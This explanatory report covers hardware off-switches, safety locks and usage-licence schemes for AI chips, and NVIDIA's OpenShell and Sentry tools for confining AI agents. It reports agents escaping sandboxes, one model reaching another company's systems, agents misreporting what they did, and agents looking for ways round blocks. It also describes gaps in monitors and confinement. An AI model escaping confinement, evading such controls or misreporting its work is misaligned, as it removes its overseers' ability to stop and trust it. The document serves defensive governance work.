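# Owner-controlled off-switches and safety locks for AI hardware and cloud compute

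## Owners, operators and the dispute over off-switches in AI chips

An off-switch for AI hardware is a mechanism that stops a chip or a server from computing. A safety lock lets the machine keep running but restricts what it may run, which networks it may reach or what data it may send. Every data centre already has controls like these, such as the power button. The dispute is over whether AI chips should have more of them, and who should control them. Some proposals would let the manufacturer or a government stop a chip remotely. Others would give the controls to the hardware's owners. Owners have less to fear from the second arrangement, but it may not reassure anyone else, because owners could also disable the controls.

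The chips in question are accelerators, which do the arithmetic that AI models need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Policymakers focus on them because hardware is easier to control than the rest of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that consume a great deal of power, exporters can deny advanced chips to particular buyers, and engineers can count a chip's operations. Production also depends on very few firms. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for hardware limits on AI, points out that one company, ASML, builds the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

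### Inside one AI server

The DGX B300 is a server that the American chip designer NVIDIA sells to data centres. According to NVIDIA, it has eight accelerators and two conventional processors (CPUs), weighs 168 kilograms and consumes 14.5 kilowatts. It has a power button on the front and a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port. Through the controller, administrators can see the server's screen, change its settings and cut its power without entering the building. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the server won't boot, but the controller still runs.

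Anyone who takes over that controller can turn the server off. In the server's manual, NVIDIA recommends putting the controller's port on a separate network behind a firewall. For servers kept at a co-location provider, a company that houses other people's servers, it recommends reaching the port only through a connection isolated from the internet.

Administrators can also reduce a machine's power without shutting it off. Each GPU has a maximum power level set in its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. People working on the server can set a lower limit, and so can administrators using a separate channel. The GPU applies the lowest limit, so any of them can slow the machine, and none can override a lower limit set by another.

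The server accepts a firmware update only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature. The checking starts from the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks the first software it loads. The Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, describes the root of trust in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations of GPU. A dedicated security processor starts as soon as the GPU has power, runs code from memory that nobody can rewrite, and works independently of the server's CPU. It has finished its own start-up by the time the operating system loads its GPU driver. The driver gives it the location of the next piece of firmware, and the security processor verifies the signature and starts that firmware. The firmware then verifies and loads the software that manages the rest of the GPU.

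Even an administrator with every operating system password gains access only after the root of trust has run, and sees only what the chip reports. A switch hidden at that level would be very hard to find from the operating system.

NVIDIA chips already store some settings, which the company's engineers call knobs. One knob controls confidential computing, which isolates a customer's data and code from whoever runs the server. Each knob has a current value, in force since the last start, and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. A control that is shown as off today can therefore come back on after a restart.

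### Vendor, owner, operator, tenant, state

The vendor, here NVIDIA, designs the chip and signs its firmware. The owner holds title to the server. The operator runs it day to day and has administrative access. A university that keeps its server in its own basement is both owner and operator, so most of these distinctions do not matter to it.

The distinction between owner and operator starts to matter when a server leaves its owner's premises. A company may keep its server at a co-location site, where another company's staff can turn it off. A cloud company may run the server and rent out its computing power to a tenant, who uses the accelerators but has no access to the management controller. The state usually can't shut the server down itself, but it can order the other parties to do it, or forbid the vendor to sell the hardware.

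### Four questions about any control

Who can trigger the off-switch, who can disable it, and who can see whether it is active? What happens by default when the signals it depends on stop arriving?

People often confuse owner-controlled switches with user-disableable ones. A control is user-disableable if the party it restricts can disable it, regardless of who can trigger it. For example, an owner might let a regulator trigger a switch but keep the right to remove it. A third-party off-switch lets someone other than the owner, operator or tenant stop the machine, and in the proposals that cause the most alarm, the owner can't remove it.

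Off-switches differ in what the machine does when no signal arrives. If the control needs a signal to stop the machine, the party under restriction can keep it running by cutting the cable. Other controls need a signal to let the machine continue, so a network failure or the issuer's bankruptcy would also shut it down. Usage licences work this way. A usage licence is a signed message that allows a chip to do a fixed amount of work before it must obtain another, so the issuer can stop the chip by not sending a new one. *Keep the Future Human* proposes using such licences to turn off AI models, along with chips that shut down according to their location.

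| Control | Who can trigger it | Who can disable it | Who can see its state | Default when signals stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power button | Anyone standing at the server | Whoever controls access to the room | Anyone standing at the server | Server keeps running |
| Remote power-off through the management controller | Administrators with its password | The operator, by disconnecting its network port | The same administrators | Server keeps running |
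| Usage licence from a vendor or state (proposed) | The issuer, by withholding the next licence | The issuer alone, if the design works as intended | The issuer; the owner only if the design allows it | Chip stops when its allowance runs out |

Answering the four questions still leaves open how much a control should stop. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls the full-chip kill switch the bluntest available tool, because many threats don't require a complete halt and a shutdown disrupts every other job on the same system. This is the engineering case for safety locks, but most controls that would enforce a rule on a chip, rather than report on its use, are still policy proposals whose published descriptions are not detailed enough to build from.

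### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected hardware kill switches altogether. It appeared in English and Chinese while NVIDIA was under pressure from the US and Chinese governments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over possible tracking functions in its H20 chip, while members of the US Congress wanted chips whose location an exporter could verify. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* reported that one American bill would also have stopped chips from booting for unauthorized users.

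Reber's main argument is that a kill switch wired into every chip creates a single point of failure. Good security layers several safeguards so that no one weakness can bring a system down. With a kill switch, an attacker who gains control of it controls every machine that contains it, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. Because the switch is part of the hardware, Reber regards it as a permanent flaw that the user can do nothing about.

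Reber also addresses the objection that phone owners can already locate or erase their phones remotely, and few people call that a backdoor. He replies that these are "optional software features, controlled by the user". He writes that a GPU with a kill switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, with a copy of each chip's key held for the government so that police could decode conversations. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the scheme, and by 1996 it had been abandoned. He argues that it shows that building in access for the authorities weakens security and drives away customers, even when the authorities mean well.

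### How far the argument reaches

This is a good argument against a secret switch, or one that the vendor or a state holds, and it still applies in part to the more careful proposals. For example, Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that spreads thousands of redundant security blocks across a chip. The redundancy makes the switch hard for an owner to bypass, but it does not protect the owner from a wrongful shutdown. The paper suggests that several independent bodies might have to approve a chip's use, but if all of them must agree, any one can stop the chip by refusing. Requiring, say, three signatures out of five would limit that danger, though three bodies could then overrule two that object.

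The fear of remote shutdown goes beyond the documented evidence. *'Kill switch'*, Sharma's November 2026 newspaper column warning of foreign control over imported chips, concedes that there is no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. The power NVIDIA acknowledges having over customers is to stop selling to them, which would leave the chips they already have running. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would stop selling to a customer building dangerous AI, according to SMARTmania, in *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*.

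But the argument barely applies to a documented switch that the owner controls, and NVIDIA's own products suggest that the company objects to other parties holding the switch. The DGX B300 ships with a remote power control, and NVIDIA addresses the risk with advice about firewalls. The company went further in September 2026, when Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reported the launch of Sentry, which can quarantine a misbehaving AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) within milliseconds. NVIDIA offers the accompanying software for customers' own premises as well as for the cloud.

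An owner-held switch also does not create the same single point of failure. A thief who steals one owner's credentials can stop only that owner's machines. NVIDIA's authority to sign firmware is the closest thing to a universal key on these servers, but it is weaker than a kill switch because someone still has to install the signed firmware.

The phrase "controlled by the user" is ambiguous. The user of a rented server could be the tenant whose job is running, the operator who has the passwords, or the owner who holds legal title. A control that the operator can disable is user-controlled from the operator's point of view, but to the tenant it looks like a remote switch held by someone else.

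*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips. It quotes Reber's sentence against NVIDIA, arguing that the checking software would be transparent and controlled by the chip's owner, and so would not be a backdoor by NVIDIA's own standard. It also usefully distinguishes a backdoor, which is hidden access to a system, from a kill switch, which deactivates a chip remotely, and spyware, which collects data without consent. A program that only estimates a chip's location need not be any of these. But the quotation omits Reber's first word, "optional", and the bill would make the checks mandatory. Owners could be able to inspect the software and run it on their own machines, yet not be allowed to switch it off.

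NVIDIA's monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, is free to owners, operators and tenants. By the end of November 2026, NVIDIA was requiring some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reported NVIDIA's assurance that its GPUs contain no remote shutdown mechanism. The program reads information from the chips and does not alter how they run, so the requirement doesn't contradict NVIDIA's stand against kill switches, but it shows how an optional feature can become a condition of doing business.

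### Off must mean off, and on must mean on

An owner who controls a switch or lock must be able to trust that it is inactive when disabled, and that a restart or firmware update will not turn it back on without the owner's knowledge. Other people must be able to trust that it works when enabled. For example, a tenant may want to know that the lock protecting its data is working, and a regulator may want to know that a limit on a training run is in force.

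NVIDIA's blog post addresses only the first test, and its only evidence is the company's word. For better evidence, both sides would turn to attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software and settings it is running. The device signs with a private key that, according to NVIDIA, only the device holds, and NVIDIA supplies the chain of certificates that authenticates the key. NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else for the external roots of trust, the separate security components that guard parts such as the management controller (NVIDIA, 2026). An owner checking that a lock is gone and a regulator checking that it is still there would both be relying on NVIDIA.

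A signature also can't establish that the underlying chip works as claimed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that outsiders would have to investigate a chip's design, its manufacture and how keys were loaded into it before they could trust the switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that governance through hardware works only if the components work and withstand attack, and finds that much of the research on adapting them remains to be done. Ansari argues that the right standard is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that no one can tamper with.

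The Clipper chip failed both tests. Its encryption algorithm was secret, so buyers could not check what they were getting. The best-known flaw, which a researcher published in 1994, let people keep the encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. Users could therefore evade a control that the authorities believed was on, though the flaw did not expose anyone's phone calls to hackers.

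## How an owner can stop or confine a running AI job

An owner can already stop an AI job with ordinary data-centre equipment, without the vendor's help or a government's permission. The owner can do this at five points: the room's power supply, the server's management controller, the network, the job scheduler (the software that assigns work to machines) and the driver (the software through which programs use a GPU). Cutting the power stops every job in the room, while the scheduler can stop one job and leave the others running.

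| Where | What stops | How fast | What the owner loses | What can start the job again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power-off | Every machine in the room, and often the cooling | At once | All unsaved work in the room | Someone restores the power; some servers then start by themselves |
| Management controller | One server | Seconds if forced, minutes if orderly | Unsaved work of every job that uses the server | An administrator, or the scheduler on other servers |
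| Network | Traffic, while the machine keeps running | As soon as the new rule takes effect | Little at first, though a job spread over several servers stalls and may fail | Anyone who can remove the rule |
| Scheduler | One job | About 30 seconds by default | Almost nothing if the job saves its work first | The scheduler itself, or a user who submits the job again |
| Driver | The programs on one or more GPUs | Seconds | Everything in GPU memory | An administrator, or the scheduler |

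### From the room's power to the driver

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button for fires and electrical accidents. It has to disconnect the backup batteries as well as the mains, or the servers will keep running. The button also cuts power to the storage system, possibly while it is writing a checkpoint, the saved copy from which a job can resume. Well-designed software therefore keeps the old checkpoint until the new one is complete. When the power returns, a setting in each server's management controller determines whether the server stays off, turns on or returns to its earlier state. An owner who wants the machines to stay off should check that setting before pressing the button.

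The management controller can force a server off in seconds, as if someone had held down the power button. It can also signal the operating system to shut down, which gives programs time to save their work, but a frozen or compromised operating system may not respond. With eight accelerators in each server, stopping a job that uses 1,024 accelerators means turning off 128 servers, so administrators would normally use a script.

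Cutting the network leaves the job in memory, where investigators can examine it. An AI agent loses contact with other computers right away. A training job usually takes longer to fail. Its accelerators have to exchange results at every step, so when the links between servers go down, they all wait until the software times out some minutes later.

In NVIDIA's newest servers, a separate processor called a data processing unit (DPU) can make this cut. The DPU, whose current model is BlueField-4, is a small computer that sits on a server's network connection and runs its own software. NVIDIA says that in its Vera Rubin generation of servers, the DPU controls all network traffic into and out of a compute node, and cloud companies set its rules through a separate management port. But some traffic between GPUs bypasses the DPU. The systems integrator WWT notes that GPUs in the same rack exchange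 data over NVLink, a direct connection that doesn't pass through it. Traffic on InfiniBand, a type of network that some training clusters use, also bypasses BlueField-4, although the DPU may still set rules for the network cards that carry it.

The scheduler is usually the best place to stop a job that isn't resisting. Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, by default give a job 30 seconds to exit after telling it to stop, then force it to end. A large model may take longer than that to save, so the owner has to set a longer delay in advance.

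Schedulers can also undo a stop. They are designed to keep jobs running through hardware failures, and they can't easily distinguish a server that an administrator has turned off from one that has broken. A scheduler may restart the job on other machines a few minutes after someone has cut the power. To prevent this, the administrator has to cancel the job in the scheduler before turning off the servers.

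An administrator can use the driver to end the programs on a GPU and set it to refuse new ones. On NVIDIA's GPUs, that setting resets when the server restarts. The commands also run in the same operating system as the job, so software that has gained administrator rights could reverse them. It could not reverse a block on a separate network switch unless it also had the switch's password.

### What a stop costs

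Suppose a training job uses 1,024 accelerators at $3 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A stop at a random moment comes, on average, 15 minutes after the last checkpoint, so the job loses 1,024 × 0.25 = 256 accelerator-hours, or $768. The worst case is a stop just before the next checkpoint, which loses twice that. The average loss is N × p × T/2, where N is the number of accelerators, p is the hourly price of each and T is the time between checkpoints in hours.

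The 1,024 accelerators also cost about $51 a minute while the servers boot, load the model and reconnect to each other, so a 15-minute restart would add $768.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss from an unexpected stop but slow the job down. If each save pauses training for a minute, saving every 15 minutes instead of every 30 adds two minutes of pauses an hour, which cost about $102. The extra saves reduce the loss by $384 per unexpected stop, so they pay for themselves only if such stops happen more than about once every four hours. Few owners would deliberately stop a job that often. An orderly stop through the scheduler is cheaper because the job can save its work just before it ends.

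An owner who stops a service that answers customers' questions loses little unfinished work, but the customers notice immediately and may have contracts that entitle them to compensation.

### Limits on software and traffic

A safety lock avoids most of these problems because the job keeps running. One common kind is an allow-list of signed software, which extends the server's signature check from firmware to ordinary programs. The owner, or a supplier the owner trusts, signs each approved program.

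Signature checks block unknown or altered programs, but they don't prevent an approved program from doing harm. This is a serious gap for AI work, much of which runs in general-purpose tools such as Python. A valid signature on Python doesn't cover the instructions a person or AI agent gives it.

Limits on outgoing traffic work even when the owner doesn't know what the software will do. The owner can list the permitted destinations, cap the amount of data that leaves, or both. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model. That leaves time to notice the theft, if somebody is watching and the thief has no other way to get the model out.

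NVIDIA's OpenShell applies limits of this kind to AI agents. It is the software part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which the company announced on 28 September 2026. The hardware part is Sentry, the watchdog mentioned earlier. NVIDIA (2026) says it built the platform after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some had misreported what they did. It compares OpenShell to a web browser, which became safe when it began to isolate each page instead of trusting the page's code. The comparison is helpful but too favourable to OpenShell, because most web pages need very little from the computer that displays them, whereas an agent must open files, log in to services and run programs to be useful.

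### A request passes through OpenShell and Sentry

An agent fixing bugs in a company's software might try to upload a file to an outside website. The agent runs on the server's CPU in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the network. Its request goes first to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox.

The supervisor checks each request's destination, the port (a numbered channel at that destination) and the program making the request. If no policy entry matches all three, it blocks the request and asks a human operator whether to allow it, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys. The agent has only placeholders, which the supervisor replaces after the request passes its checks, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*.

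If the policy allows the upload, the request reaches the BlueField-4 processor, where Sentry runs. According to NVIDIA (2026), a program there called DOCA Tower decrypts the request and checks it against further rules. A second program, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from outside to see what is running in the agent's environment. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a guide for the previous generation of the processor, gives examples of what Argus can report: new processes, connections that give an outsider control of the machine, and a digital fingerprint of each running program.

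Sentry combines the two kinds of information, so it could, for instance, refuse a request to a permitted website because the program that sent it doesn't match the approved fingerprint. Specialised AI models can also check the agent's messages for signs that it is drifting from its task.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* reports that when Sentry finds a violation, it can block the access or cut the agent's communications. In NVIDIA's design, BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and its AI model, so cutting communications also leaves the agent unable to work out its next step. A script the agent had already started might still keep running inside the server until something stopped it separately.

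The second set of checks matters most if the agent escapes from its sandbox and takes over the server's operating system. The supervisor might then fail, but Sentry runs on separate hardware. If the first barrier refuses a request, the refusal could itself prompt the agent to look for a way round it. *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that NVIDIA lists blocked actions among the things that lead agents to stray from their tasks, along with bugs, missing tools and unclear instructions.

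Both products confine agents rather than model training. OpenShell controls programs on the CPU, and Sentry monitors the network connection and the server's memory. Neither is designed to limit how much arithmetic a GPU does, so an owner who wants to cap a training run needs another way to do it.

### Who writes the rules

The organisation that runs the agents writes the policy, and NVIDIA supplies the tools and defaults. Lacsina reports that the platform's approach is "nothing is permitted by default", but some of the defaults are looser than that might suggest. OpenShell blocks every destination that isn't on the list, but the agent can send any kind of web request to a listed destination unless the operator adds rules for individual requests. By default, OpenShell logs violations of those rules and lets the requests through. It blocks them only if the operator switches from "audit" to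 "enforce".

NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check that the rules are right, which is sensible because enforcing wrong rules would break legitimate work. But an owner may see rules in the policy, assume they are in force, and never turn on enforcement.

OpenShell also records a fingerprint of each approved program when the program first runs, and refuses it network access if the fingerprint later changes. This check does not detect tampering before the first run, because OpenShell would record the altered program's fingerprint as the correct one.

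Administrators can change the network rules and withdraw an agent's credentials while it is running, so they can confine an agent that worries them without ending its work. To change the rules on files and processes, they have to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. An operator's approval of a new destination persists across restarts until someone destroys the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce lets users approve such requests in the messaging program Slack. This is convenient, but a hasty approval could widen an agent's permissions for weeks.

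Large organisations can impose one policy on every sandbox. While it is in force, OpenShell rejects changes to individual sandboxes, but the operator's administrators can delete the global policy with a single command, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. Neither the agent nor the team that uses it should be able to remove this lock, but anyone who obtains an administrator's password could. On a rented machine, the administrators may work for a cloud company rather than for the agent's owner.

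NVIDIA includes a policy prover to help reviewers. It uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits the operator has set. If the policy doesn't, the tool can produce an example of a forbidden action that the policy would allow. It can't check whether the limits are wise, so an agent may leak a secret to a permitted website while following every rule.

### What is available, and how fast it is

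OpenShell is available now as free software, and developers can extend it to Arm and Intel systems. Sentry is an optional part of a reference design, which is a blueprint for equipment that other companies can build. It needs supported hardware with a BlueField-4, so an owner of older servers can try OpenShell but can't add Sentry just by installing software.

NVIDIA says that Sentry acts within milliseconds, but it is unclear what period this covers. WAM's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026), whose wording follows NVIDIA's announcement, says that when an agent tries to cross its boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". That seems to include all the time from the attempt to the stop. Hardwareluxx applies the figure only to enforcement, which begins after Sentry has found a violation.

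Checking a destination against a list takes very little time, but establishing that an agent has drifted from its task may take many messages, and the agent can act in the meantime. NVIDIA says the AI models that look for drift can work either inline or out of band. An inline check can hold a request until there is a decision, but with an out-of-band check the request may already have gone.

Buyers can't rely on the claim without published test conditions, including when timing starts and stops, how many agents Sentry was monitoring and what kind of violation it faced. They also need error rates, since a fast system could still miss violations or quarantine agents that had done nothing wrong. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour.

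### Why one site is easy and many are hard

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy". Someone could pull the plug or block internet access. According to the article, a global kill switch might mean shutting down the internet.

How hard it is to stop a job that runs on several sites depends on the type of job. Large-scale training usually keeps all the accelerators working in step, so losing one site halts the whole run until someone reorganises it. A service that answers users' questions is much harder to stop. Its operators keep copies at several sites so that the others take over automatically if one fails, whether the cause is a power cut or an off-switch at that site.

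Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, is more pessimistic about agents. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and memory. Nguyen told USA Today that a harness may need only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can switch to another company's model or to a Chinese model. He concludes that only shutting down the internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

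Nguyen is probably right that stopping an agent cannot be guaranteed, but it is easier in practice than his argument suggests. The harness may be tiny, but the most capable models need expensive accelerators that somebody owns. An agent that moves to another company's model needs an account there, which that company can close. Switching models would not help an agent on a server with Sentry, because its requests to any outside model would still have to pass through the same processor. Nguyen's argument is strongest for an agent that has already left its owner's machines and can use stolen accounts or a model that somebody else runs without restrictions.

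In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its sandbox and accessed the internal systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. OpenAI could turn off its own servers but not Hugging Face's. Stopping a job that reaches several companies' systems requires each company to learn that it needs to act, and then to do so.

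Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. Other specialists in the article recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that administrators can revoke its access separately, and issuing credentials that expire. Expiring credentials are especially useful against scattered copies, because even a copy the owner hasn't found loses access unless someone renews its credentials, much as a chip would stop without a new usage licence. Expiring credentials don't affect accounts that the agent obtained elsewhere.

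Vermeer thinks the harder question is whether a company would use its switch at all. Turning off a data centre stops every customer's work along with the rogue agent, and the company may face lawsuits and lose business. If it isn't liable for the damage the agent does, it may be rational not to use the switch. At the illustrative price used above, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose $300,000 for each hour it was off, before any compensation. Stopping one job through the scheduler might cost less than $1,000. More selective controls would therefore make owners much less reluctant to act, at least when they know which job to stop.

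A bill in Congress would have officials use such a switch, but Vermeer also doubts that they are well placed to do so. A decision to shut down a model has to be quick and well informed, and the operator knows more about what is happening. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, objects that the bill could make foreign AI more attractive, and that a kill switch could also disable AI systems that defend against cyberattacks. Owners face the second problem too, because cutting the power to a room during an attack would stop the agents repairing the damage as well as the one causing it.

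### When attackers get hold of the switch

An off-switch is also useful to anyone who wants to cause an outage. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in the management controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Attackers who could reach a vulnerable controller could take complete control of it. They could then turn the server off, make it restart endlessly, install malicious firmware or damage it permanently. In June 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have used.

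This weakens the argument that an owner-held switch endangers only one owner. Each owner had separate passwords, but many relied on the same AMI software, and the flaw made the passwords irrelevant. Shared code can therefore recreate Reber's single point of failure, even if no vendor or government holds a master key.

The owners still had defences they would lack against a switch wired permanently into a chip. AMI issued a fix, which owners could install themselves once their server's manufacturer had adapted it. Those who had followed the standard advice to keep the controllers on a separate network were much harder to attack from outside. Splitting that network into sections also prevents an intruder who gets into one section from turning off the whole data centre.

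Newer controls need the same precautions. Anyone who took over the management port of a BlueField-4 might be able to cut off every agent on the server, or remove the rules that confine them. OpenShell's central gateway can be set to allow access without a login, and NVIDIA warns against exposing a gateway configured this way to shared or public networks. Owners can also require a second person to approve any command that affects many machines, and set an alarm for unexpected power commands. Waiting for a second approval slows the response in an emergency, so the requirement makes more sense for shutting down a whole site than for stopping one job.

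An owner who thinks the remaining risk is too great can unplug the management controller's network port, but someone will then have to turn the server off in person.

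## Chips that need a licence to keep running

A chip that depends on usage licences stops working when nobody renews them, whereas the data-centre controls in the previous section need someone to send a command. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a network connection, so someone could deliver the licence file on a memory stick.

The most detailed designs come from James Petrie. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version he could devise, which a vendor might add to existing chips through a firmware update. His 2025 design needs new chips.

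### The firmware version, step by step

In the 2024 design a licence is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip and the licence's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits, and an accelerator gets through more than a billion of them a second. The issuer signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The chip then does the following:

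1. It starts with secure boot, the signature check on firmware described earlier. This blocks firmware that someone has altered to remove the licence check. A version counter blocks genuine older firmware that never had it.
2. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
3. It checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number.
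4. If no licence passes, it reports that it needs one and does no computing until it gets it.
5. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and then adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other things a chip could meter, such as energy, memory transfers or arithmetic operations, and notes that metering several at once would make tampering harder. Petrie aimed only to turn chips on or off, regardless of what they were computing. He therefore expects the firmware to be simpler than the firmware for NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise when a chip was mining.

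The permanent record in step 5 is hard to build because people can rewrite ordinary storage. Petrie suggests using fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn once and nobody can restore. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses, and each licence would use one up. A chip without any could instead generate a random request every time it starts and wait for the issuer to sign it, but then it could not restart without the issuer's help.

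The meter is in ordinary memory, so if the power goes off, the chip loses whatever remained of its current licence but keeps any unused ones.

### How long a licence lasts

A licence for N cycles lasts N/f seconds on a chip that runs at f cycles per second. To run for a week (604,800 seconds), a chip at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, needs 604,800 × 1.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.03 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Petrie's example licence, for 10¹⁵ cycles, would last that chip about 6.8 days. An owner could make the one-week licence last almost ten days by slowing the clock to 1.2 GHz, but the chip would do no more work in total.

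A chip with a weekly licence can keep running for up to seven days after the issuer withholds the next one. If the owner has stored two more licences, it can run for up to 21 days. Petrie recommends storing several so that honest owners don't suffer interruptions. He also worries about stockpiling, and suggests that before issuing more licences, a regulator ask for an attestation that the old ones have been used.

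A large training job may stall long before most of its chips' licences expire. Suppose that 1,024 chips started weekly licences at random times and have no spare licences stored. On average, the first chip will stop about ten minutes after renewals end, and a job that needs all the chips to run in sync will stop with it. The owner could then drop that chip and continue with the others, or avoid the problem by starting all the licences at the same time.

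The reserve of spare licences that delays a stop also keeps the owner's chips running if the issuer is unreachable, whether because of a cyberattack, a cut cable or a clerical mistake. At the earlier rate of $3 an hour per accelerator, leaving 1,024 accelerators idle for a day would cost about $74,000. The table below assumes that the chips run constantly and that the owner replaces each spare licence as soon as a chip opens it.

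| Licence length | Spares in store | Outage that every chip survives | Longest time to stop a chip | Licences per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | None | 1 day | 365 |
| 7 days | 0 | None | 7 days | 52 |
| 1 day | 6 | 6 days | 7 days | 365 |
| 7 days | 2 | 14 days | 21 days | 52 |

With a single weekly licence, an outage could begin just as the licence runs out, so the owner has no guaranteed protection. Seven daily licences, one in use and six stored, also allow a stop within a week but guarantee six days of cover. Short licences with several spares are therefore better for both sides, provided the chip can record them all. A chip with 100 spare fuses, using one per licence, could run on weekly licences for almost two years, but on daily ones for only a little over three months. On existing chips, the licences would probably have to be long, so a stop would be slow.

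A chip can slow down instead of halting when its allowance ends. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance, so a week's work would take nearly two years. That rules out serious training, but the owner might still be able to test the machine or save what was on it.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware version has one check and one main body of code, so an attacker needs to defeat it only once per chip. A flaw in a signed firmware release could also help an attacker on every chip still able to run that release. Petrie acknowledges that the design is open to physical attacks, though he thinks these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low,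 even though it proposes using licences to enforce a worldwide pause in training the largest models.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing this work and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

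To get a licence, a block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the owner passes it to the issuer. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. It uses a new nonce each time, so an old licence won't work, and the block doesn't need a fuse to record that the licence has been used.

Petrie's main argument for this design is that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits right beside them, and then do the same on the next chip. In computer security, an attacker normally needs to find only one hole. The design is meant to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The issuer's public key is wired into the circuit during manufacture, so firmware updates can't change it, and the main design has no secret on the chip to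 extract.

This defence is convincing against attacks that must be repeated on each block, but less so against a flaw that every block shares. To address shared flaws, the paper proposes mixing several types of block, some with different cryptography and some with none. A stolen signing key would also get past every block that accepts it at once. Ansari also objects that the blocks are spread over the chip's surface with no tamper-proof enclosure. A rival proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, seals the chip in a box with a supervising processor.

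The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100. However, they would need many licences. One of the paper's calculations assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, or 2,000 signed licences per chip per day. Each round of requests also sends about ten kilobytes out of the data centre. According to the paper, this may trouble owners who keep their machines off the internet. Their concern would be reasonable, since the requests contain random numbers, which look much like encrypted data.

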